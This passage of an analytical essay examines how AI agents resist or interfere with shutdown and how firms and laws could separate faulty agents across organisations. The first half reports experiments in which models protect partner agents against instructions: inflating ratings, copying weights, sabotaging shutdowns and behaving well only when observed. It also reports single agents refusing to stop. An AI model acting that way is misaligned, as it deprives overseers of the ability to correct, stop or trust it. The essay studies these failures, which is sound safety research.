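interfere: fP + (1 − f)U

Interfering is better by (g − f)(U − P). This is positive whenever the partner is of any use at all, however small. But Thornley assumes that the agent is indifferent to whether it has interfered and cares only about what happens afterwards. If it also counts disobedience as a cost c, it interferes only when

(g − f)(U − P) > c

Suppose the purchasing agent values the month's deliveries at 100 points with the freight agent and 90 with a replacement, and interfering would cut the freight agent's chance of being shut down from 100% to 20%. Interfering then has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10, or 8 points, so the purchasing agent interferes only if it would lose fewer than 8 points by disobeying.

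The argument applies only if the agent knows about the shutdown and has some way to interfere. In the experiments, the researchers supplied that knowledge, but the purchasing agent normally has no way of knowing that the haulier plans to retire its freight agent. The purchasing agent can inflate the freight agent's rating but has no access to the haulier's own controls, so it can interfere only if the haulier bases the decision on ratings.

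Of the argument's premises, the partner's usefulness fits the partner experiments worst. A critic that saved its partner failed at its assigned job, and none of the scenarios that the replication describes gave it a later task that required the partner. The Stuttgart and Oxford agents had no task at all. Usefulness might explain why trusted partners received more protection, but it hardly explains why a critic protected a partner with a trust score of 2.1. The argument fits the maths problems better, because shutdown would have kept the model from finishing its list.

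Instructions affect the cost of disobedience, c. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when asked. An agent can likewise prefer to finish its task but prefer to stop if its principal tells it to. GPT-5's drop from about 90% to 0% after one added instruction suggests that c can be large. But an instruction isn't always enough. It wasn't in one California scenario, where the critic was told to carry out the shutdown itself if its partner failed. In the Stuttgart and Oxford study, an explicit ban on interfering reduced sabotage but didn't end it.

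Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this supports predictions of resistance when the stakes are catastrophic, partly because nothing in the maths test would have caused significant harm. That seems right about the single-agent evidence, since an agent that carries on with maths problems might not do so if people's lives were at risk.

### Conflicting instructions, role-play and contrived tests

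Critics of these experiments argue that researchers create the resistance by giving models conflicting orders. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 that supports this criticism in the case of self-preservation. Models' scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of their goal. It almost disappeared without such language, which businesses rarely use.

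The objection is weaker for partner protection. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language of that kind. The models also don't seem to have misunderstood their orders. In the replication, Kimi K2.5 recognised the conflict in its reasoning and gave a justification in 99% of the runs in which it saved a partner's weights against instructions. However, GPT-4.1-mini labelled the reasoning, and a written justification may not be the real cause of the behaviour.

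A model might instead be playing the loyal colleague, a character common in human writing. The replication tested a related idea by replacing the AI partner with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, people and AI partners received about the same protection. This is evidence against a loyalty specific to AI systems. It is consistent with leniency towards colleagues in general, or with the general aversion to harming others that the California team raised as a possibility, according to Fortune (2026). It doesn't rule out role-play, since a model could play a loyal colleague to either a person or an AI.

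*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) points out that the team avoided the question of motive by defining protection purely by what a model did. That is enough to show a problem for the haulier, because an inflated rating keeps a bad freight agent in service whatever the cause. The cause matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem. In the replication's test of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the combined rate of the four protective behaviours was 16.3% early in training and 15.1% at the end. Over the same period, the rate of moving a partner's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, so a developer that checked only for this behaviour would have thought the training was working, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

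The hardest objection to answer is still that the scenarios are contrived. Song's team repeated the weights test in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved the weights. However, the company and the threatened partner were fictional. For single agents, Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise the developer sessions as tests, and some models still refused to stop in them, including Qwen 3.8 27B in 6.1% of cases.

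The Stuttgart and Oxford study is the best evidence of how much the setting matters. Sabotage almost disappeared when the agents had an unrelated task, and fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. Most business agents have unrelated tasks, so a sabotage rate of 38.3% is probably far too high for ordinary work. But the rate rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. An agent that supervises others and switches them off if they fail would be in that position. A firm would do better to give that job to a person or a simple program.

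### Systems that are hard to switch off without resisting

A shutdown can fail even if no agent opposes it. Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after British officials asked him that question, and he separates a system's motive for avoiding shutdown from the practical reasons why people can't manage it. He calls the practical difficulty "un-unpluggability" and lists six properties that cause it:

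- Rapidity: the system becomes powerful before anyone can react.
- Imperceptibility: nobody notices its power or the harm it will do.
- Robustness: no single part brings it down when it fails.
- Dependence: removing it would damage other things people value.
- Defence: it can use weapons, persuasion or legal protection against attempts to disable it.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows.

Most of the ways a shutdown can fail don't require an agent that wants to survive. Engineers add backup servers to keep a freight agent running through a power cut, and the same servers make the agent harder to switch off. Work that the agent has already delegated can also continue after the agent is shut down, even if no agent resists.

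The jam maker could tell dependence from interference by rehearsing the freight agent's removal several times, telling the purchasing agent about it in half the rehearsals and hiding it in the rest. If deliveries fail equally often either way, the factory depends on the freight agent and needs a second way to book trucks. If the removal itself fails more often when the purchasing agent knows about it, that agent may be interfering, in which case the jam maker would need to take away its influence over the shutdown.

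Sourbut expects dependence, which he says includes emotional attachment to AI systems as well as economic need, to cause trouble sooner than the other properties. People who rely on a system have a reason to fight its removal, and they can do so openly and lawfully. If the haulier announced that it would retire the freight agent on Friday, a supermarket with 40 deliveries booked for the weekend might threaten to take its business elsewhere. The haulier could then still be running the agent on Monday, even if the agent itself did not resist being shut down.

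## Who can separate agents that belong to different organisations?

Any firm can switch off its own agent, but cutting a faulty agent off from everyone it deals with requires power over other firms' systems, and that power has to come from a contract or a law. The haulier can retire its freight agent on Friday if it is willing to upset the supermarket, but the jam maker can't, because the agent belongs to another company.

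### How authority shrinks from tier to tier

Within one organisation, stopping agents is a management decision. Reid and colleagues recommend that the people who review agents' work also have authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw its tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. Otherwise they can approve work but can't intervene. Even with that authority, they may need the host's help to stop an agent completely if a software company hosts it.

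When firms link their agents under shared rules, each firm still controls only its own agents. The jam maker can refuse the freight agent's messages, but the agent will keep serving the haulier's other customers. A platform that all the firms use can ban an agent if its terms allow it. AI Village, the public experiment, banned OpenAI's o3 after months of false claims. The ban covered only the Village, and the operator had set up the agents itself, so it didn't need another owner's agreement.

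In an open environment, nobody can order all the agents to stop. Stock exchanges already halt trading, software registries withdraw bad releases, and computer emergency teams share warnings. Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these methods across platforms. It is also unclear whether an operator that ordered a wide halt would be legally protected against claims for the interruption.

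| Tier | Who can stop one faulty agent | Who can stop every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation that governs the system | The same organisation |
| Federated governance | Its owner, or the platform within its own service if the terms allow | The platform, within its own service if the terms allow |
| Open environment | Its owner, though others can refuse to deal with it | Nobody |

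### Why firms stay connected

Firms may also keep connections that harm them all. Suppose ten firms each gain 5 a year from connecting their agents, and each firm's connection imposes an expected loss of 1 a year on every one of the ten, including itself. With all ten connected, each firm gains 5 and expects to lose 10, a net loss of 5 a year. If all ten separated, each would be at 0.

A firm that leaves alone gives up 5 and saves itself only 1. It falls from −5 to −9, because the other nine connections still cost it 9. The same comparison holds however many others have left, so no firm has a reason to go first. In general, if a connection earns its owner b and costs each of n firms c, firms are stuck in this way whenever

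c < b < nc

The calculation assumes that a firm keeps suffering from the others' connections after it has left. That is realistic if the agents are pushing up prices or tying up all the trucks, but less so for a malicious command, which usually needs a connection to reach its victim. If only a share s of the loss reaches a firm that has left, a firm that leaves alone ends up with −9s, which is better than the −5 it gets by staying when s is below 5/9 (about 56%). Firms therefore have their own reasons to escape harm that arrives mainly through their own link, while harm that spills over to outsiders calls for an agreement or a law.

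Suppose m of the ten firms agree to leave together. Each gives up 5 and saves m, so they benefit if at least six sign. With exactly six, the leavers improve from −5 to −4, while the four that stay connected rise to 1. Every firm would prefer to be one of the four. The agreement can last if it takes effect only once six have signed, because if one dropped out, everyone would return to −5. Each signatory would also have to check that the others had disconnected.

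Switching costs can block even a unanimous exit. If each firm must spend 8 on new software, training and contracts, and gains 5 a year from leaving, the exit takes 1.6 years to pay for itself. A manager judged on this year's results would vote against it. The cost also tends to rise the longer the firms wait, because employees who used to place orders by telephone move to other jobs.

Dependence on one supplier makes matters worse. If all ten firms rent their agents from the same company, that company can overcharge each firm by almost 8 in total before switching to an equally good rival is worthwhile. A model supplier can also separate agents that belong to many different organisations by cutting off access, which its customers cannot do. In June 2025, Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding-tool company Windsurf, complained that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct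 access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. But a shutdown would stop sound agents along with faulty ones, and the supplier would time it to suit itself.

### Six tools and who must act

Reid and colleagues divide a federated system's shared rules into an agreement that binds the organisations and an infrastructure that their agents use. Most tools for separating agents need both, so a firm can't put those tools in place by itself.

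| Tool | Who must act | How it helps with separation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | The platform runs the registry, and firms register their agents | A suspended agent can't return under a new name |
| Joined logs | Each firm signs its own records, and the platform joins them | Firms can see which agents were involved |
| Joint testing | The agreement requires it, the platform hosts it, and firms enter their agents | Firms learn what breaks when an agent goes |
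| Suspension rights | Firms grant them by contract, and the platform applies them | Somebody can act without the owner's consent |
| Cancellation periods | The platform sets them, and principals use them | A principal can undo a bad deal before the goods move |
| Incident reporting | The agreement requires it, and the firm that finds a problem reports it | Partners can disconnect before the problem reaches them |

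Suspending an agent achieves little if its owner can register it again an hour later. On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 each. A purchasing portal could require each firm to prove who it is before registering an agent. Reid and colleagues find that on the open internet, the technical standards for proving identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Cancelling a credential is also hard there, because nobody is in touch with everyone who might rely on it.

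When the haulier signs its record of a booking, the signature proves that the haulier committed itself to that account, but not that the booking happened as described. The signature is still useful in a dispute, because others can detect whether the haulier has changed the record since signing it.

Commercial secrecy hinders joint testing. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising Hammond and colleagues' report, notes that developers will have to work more closely on safety testing and that governments may need to step in to overcome commercial sensitivities. The two glassworks, for example, would be reluctant to show each other how their sales agents negotiate. An independent host could run the tests and give each firm only the results about its own agent, but the firms would have to trust the host.

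Reid and colleagues mention suspension mainly in an example of price collusion, where a marketplace automatically bars the sellers' agents from trading. A firm that wanted this protection in its dealings with partners would need a contract clause stating who can suspend an agent, on what evidence and for how long, and what happens to orders already in progress.

The hardest part of the clause is deciding who pays for mistakes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the freight agent is faulty. If it is, leaving it running will cost the portal's users £10,000. If it isn't, suspending it will cost the haulier £2,000. The expected cost is £1,400 for suspending and £3,000 for waiting, so the portal should suspend. But if the portal must compensate the haulier for a wrongful suspension and owes the users nothing for a late one, it pays nothing by waiting. A clause that protects the portal from liability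 for suspensions made in good faith would remove this bias. It should also give the haulier a quick appeal, since a rival might report a sound agent to take the haulier's business.

Cancellation periods can also be abused. Gilbert + Tobin give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A purchasing agent could do the same with trucks if cancelling cost nothing. A small cancellation fee would discourage this and still let the jam maker get out of an expensive mistake.

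Incident reporting has the same structure as the ten-firm problem. A firm that reports a failure embarrasses itself, and its partners get most of the benefit. Firms deciding case by case would therefore often keep quiet, which is a good reason to write a duty to report into the agreement.

### Laws that require a way to stop or leave

Two EU laws already make it easier for firms to leave their suppliers, and a third, the AI Act, will require a way to stop certain AI systems. None of the three laws was written for networks of agents.

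The AI Act has two such duties, both limited to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to override or reverse its output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

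*Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, separately requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The organisation must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. However, it suspends only its own use. If fifty companies use the same agent and one suspends it, the other forty-nine may keep it running until they have their own reasons to suspend it or an authority intervenes.

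Neither duty applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. *Article 113* on the same site gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date on which Article 14 will apply.

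Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies to plan how they would leave any outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. Under Article 28, a firm's exit strategy must let it leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. The firm has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must provide a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running.

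DORA also comes closest to giving an authority the power to separate many organisations at once. Under Article 42, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a service from a provider that the EU has designated as critical, or to end the contract. Supervisors must first consider the effect on the firms that rely on the service, so the power is better suited to a long-running weakness at a cloud company than to an agent that has been sending bad orders for ten minutes.

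The Data Act's rules on leaving cloud services, which have applied since 12 September 2025, limit how long a switch can take and what providers can charge for it. A provider can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the switch within 30 days after that. If this is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers no more than the switch costs the provider, and after that they may charge nothing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-built services and smaller providers.

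| Law | Who it binds | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A way for people to halt the system safely | Begins 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Suspending use and warning others if the system may present a risk | Begins 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| DORA, Article 28 | Financial firms | Tested exit plans for important IT services | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
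| Data Act, Chapter VI | Cloud providers | Letting customers switch within fixed times | Applies since 12 September 2025, with switching charges banned from 12 January 2027 |

These laws would do little for the jam maker. Buying jars is not a high-risk use of AI, and the jam maker isn't a bank. If it rents its purchasing agent as a cloud service, the Data Act would probably let it move to another provider within about three months and take its data with it. The Act wouldn't let it demand anything of the haulier, which sells transport rather than cloud services. The laws regulate a firm's relationship with its technology suppliers, but the agents in the jar order mostly depend on the agents of trading partners.

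### What bank resolution plans can teach

Bank regulators have spent more than a decade planning for a similar problem, which is how to remove a failing institution that others depend on. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could be wound up quickly without bringing down the financial system. In the EU, authorities write the plans. Like an exit plan under DORA, a resolution plan lists critical services and what they depend on, but it aims to keep essential services going for everyone as the bank fails, rather than to help one customer leave a supplier.

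The evidence on whether the plans work is mixed. In April 2016, US regulators jointly rejected plans from five of the eight largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, even though these banks had been submitting plans for several years. A firm's assurance that it could be removed safely was evidently weak evidence until someone with authority had examined it.

Spain's Banco Popular is the most encouraging example. In June 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board took control of the bank overnight, wiped out its shareholders and sold it to Santander for one euro. The bank opened as usual in the morning. However, its resolution plan had favoured a different method, turning creditors' claims into shares. The legal powers and a willing buyer seem to have mattered more than the details of the plan.

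When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but chose instead to arrange a takeover by UBS, with a government guarantee against some of the losses. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* that the plan would have been a workable alternative, although it found problems that needed fixing. Nobody has yet carried out such a plan on one of the world's largest banks.

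Agents would be harder to deal with than banks for two reasons. Authorities usually close a bank at night or over a weekend, when most markets are shut, but agents can keep trading at all hours. A resolution authority also has legal power over a bank's owners, creditors and contracts, and nobody has equivalent power over a network of agents. Even with a detailed plan for removing the freight agent, the jam maker would still have to ask the haulier to carry it out.

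A rule from banking might transfer better. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, most of its trading partners cancelled their derivatives contracts, which made the collapse more disorderly. In 2014, 18 large banks signed a protocol agreeing to wait, usually for a day or two, before cancelling contracts with a bank in resolution. Users of the jar-trade portal could adopt a similar rule. If the portal suspended the freight agent, customers would keep their existing bookings for 24 hours while an employee took over the agent's work, which would prevent a rush for the remaining trucks.

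### Liability when no agent is at fault

If firms had to pay for the harm their connections cause, they would have a stronger reason to separate. In the ten-firm example, each connection costs the other nine firms a total of 9 a year. A firm is 4 better off staying connected than leaving, so any bill above 4 would make it leave. However, it is difficult to work out whom to bill.

Suppose the purchasing agent books a truck and rebooks if it gets no confirmation within an hour. The freight agent treats each new request for the same load as a replacement and drops the old one. Supplier A's sales agent needs two hours to confirm a collection. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they cancel every booking before the sales agent can confirm it, so no truck comes and the factory loses £12,000.

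Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Better records can show which agents took part, but they can't identify the decisive mistake because no agent made one. Gilbert + Tobin list three questions the law has to resolve in such cases: which agent is primarily accountable, whether its developer or user should have foreseen the effect of dealing with somebody else's agent, and how to divide liability among the agents that contributed.

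Courts have dealt with uncertain causes before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot was not the one that hit. In the truck example, however, all three firms may have acted reasonably, so a negligence claim would probably fail and the jam maker would bear the loss.

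The firms could agree in advance to split such losses equally, at £4,000 each, but this would weaken their incentive to prevent them. If any one firm could have prevented the £12,000 loss by spending £6,000 on testing, the three together would have saved £6,000, yet no firm would spend £6,000 to avoid paying £4,000. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That might be the haulier, if it could change its replacement rule for £500, or the portal, which has access to all three agents' messages. A firm that carries this risk for others will want to charge more for its services, and may refuse to connect at all if it can't estimate the risk.

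The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon help some victims. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

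The directive still requires at least one defective product, and it protects people rather than companies. A shopper injured by a faulty delivery robot could use it, but the jam maker couldn't claim for its idle factory. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Liability for losses between firms therefore depends mainly on national law and their contracts.

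### Mandatory rules or voluntary standards?

The incentive to stay connected is also the reason for mandatory rules. Suppose each of the ten firms could reduce the loss its connection causes every firm from 1 to 0.2 by spending 2 a year on logs, testing and a reliable way to disconnect. A firm that did this alone would spend 2 to save itself 0.8, so none would volunteer. If a law required it of all ten, each would gain 5 from its own connection, lose 2 from the ten connections together and spend 2 on the safeguards. Each would end up with a net gain of 1, compared with a net loss of 5 now and 0 if the firms separated completely.

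Firms that voluntarily restrain their agents may put themselves at a disadvantage. Reid and colleagues argue that if one firm's agents hold back from a shared resource, competitors' agents quickly take what it leaves unused. Voluntary controls are even less likely to stop collusion, because the firms that profit from it have no reason to adopt them.

Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that legislators don't know the figures. If the required measures cost 6 a year instead of 2, each firm would end up at −3, and all of them would have done better to disconnect. A fixed rule can also become outdated quickly while protocols such as A2A are still changing. Standards can be revised more easily and apply across borders without a treaty. Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over far more business than a small jam maker can.

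Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates behind secure web connections, as a model for agent identity. Its certificates became nearly universal without a law requiring them, but each website that installed one immediately gained a secure connection for its visitors. A shared identity or message format could spread in the same way, because a firm that adopts it can trade with more partners. Firms are less likely to provide incident reports or grant suspension rights voluntarily, because these mostly benefit others.

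The banks' agreement not to cancel contracts immediately when a bank fails shows how voluntary action can fall short. The large banks signed it, but investment funds had little reason to, since signing meant giving up the right to leave a failing bank first. The industry's standard was workable, and in 2017 US regulators extended it to funds that traded with the largest banks by requiring those banks to put the pause into their contracts.

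In aviation, states agree on common standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization and enforce them through their own laws. Reid and colleagues note that this shared framework makes a flight from Sydney to Singapore routine, although it involves two national regulators. A similar arrangement for agents could let engineers define how a suspension notice works while national legislators decide who must obey one.

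Neither route is quick. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's requirement for a stop button will have taken more than six and a half years to come into effect. The Commission delayed the high-risk rules partly because the detailed technical standards they rely on were not ready. Reid and colleagues warn that shared safeguards take little effort to build while open networks of agents are still forming, but may be impossible to add once agents operate there at scale.
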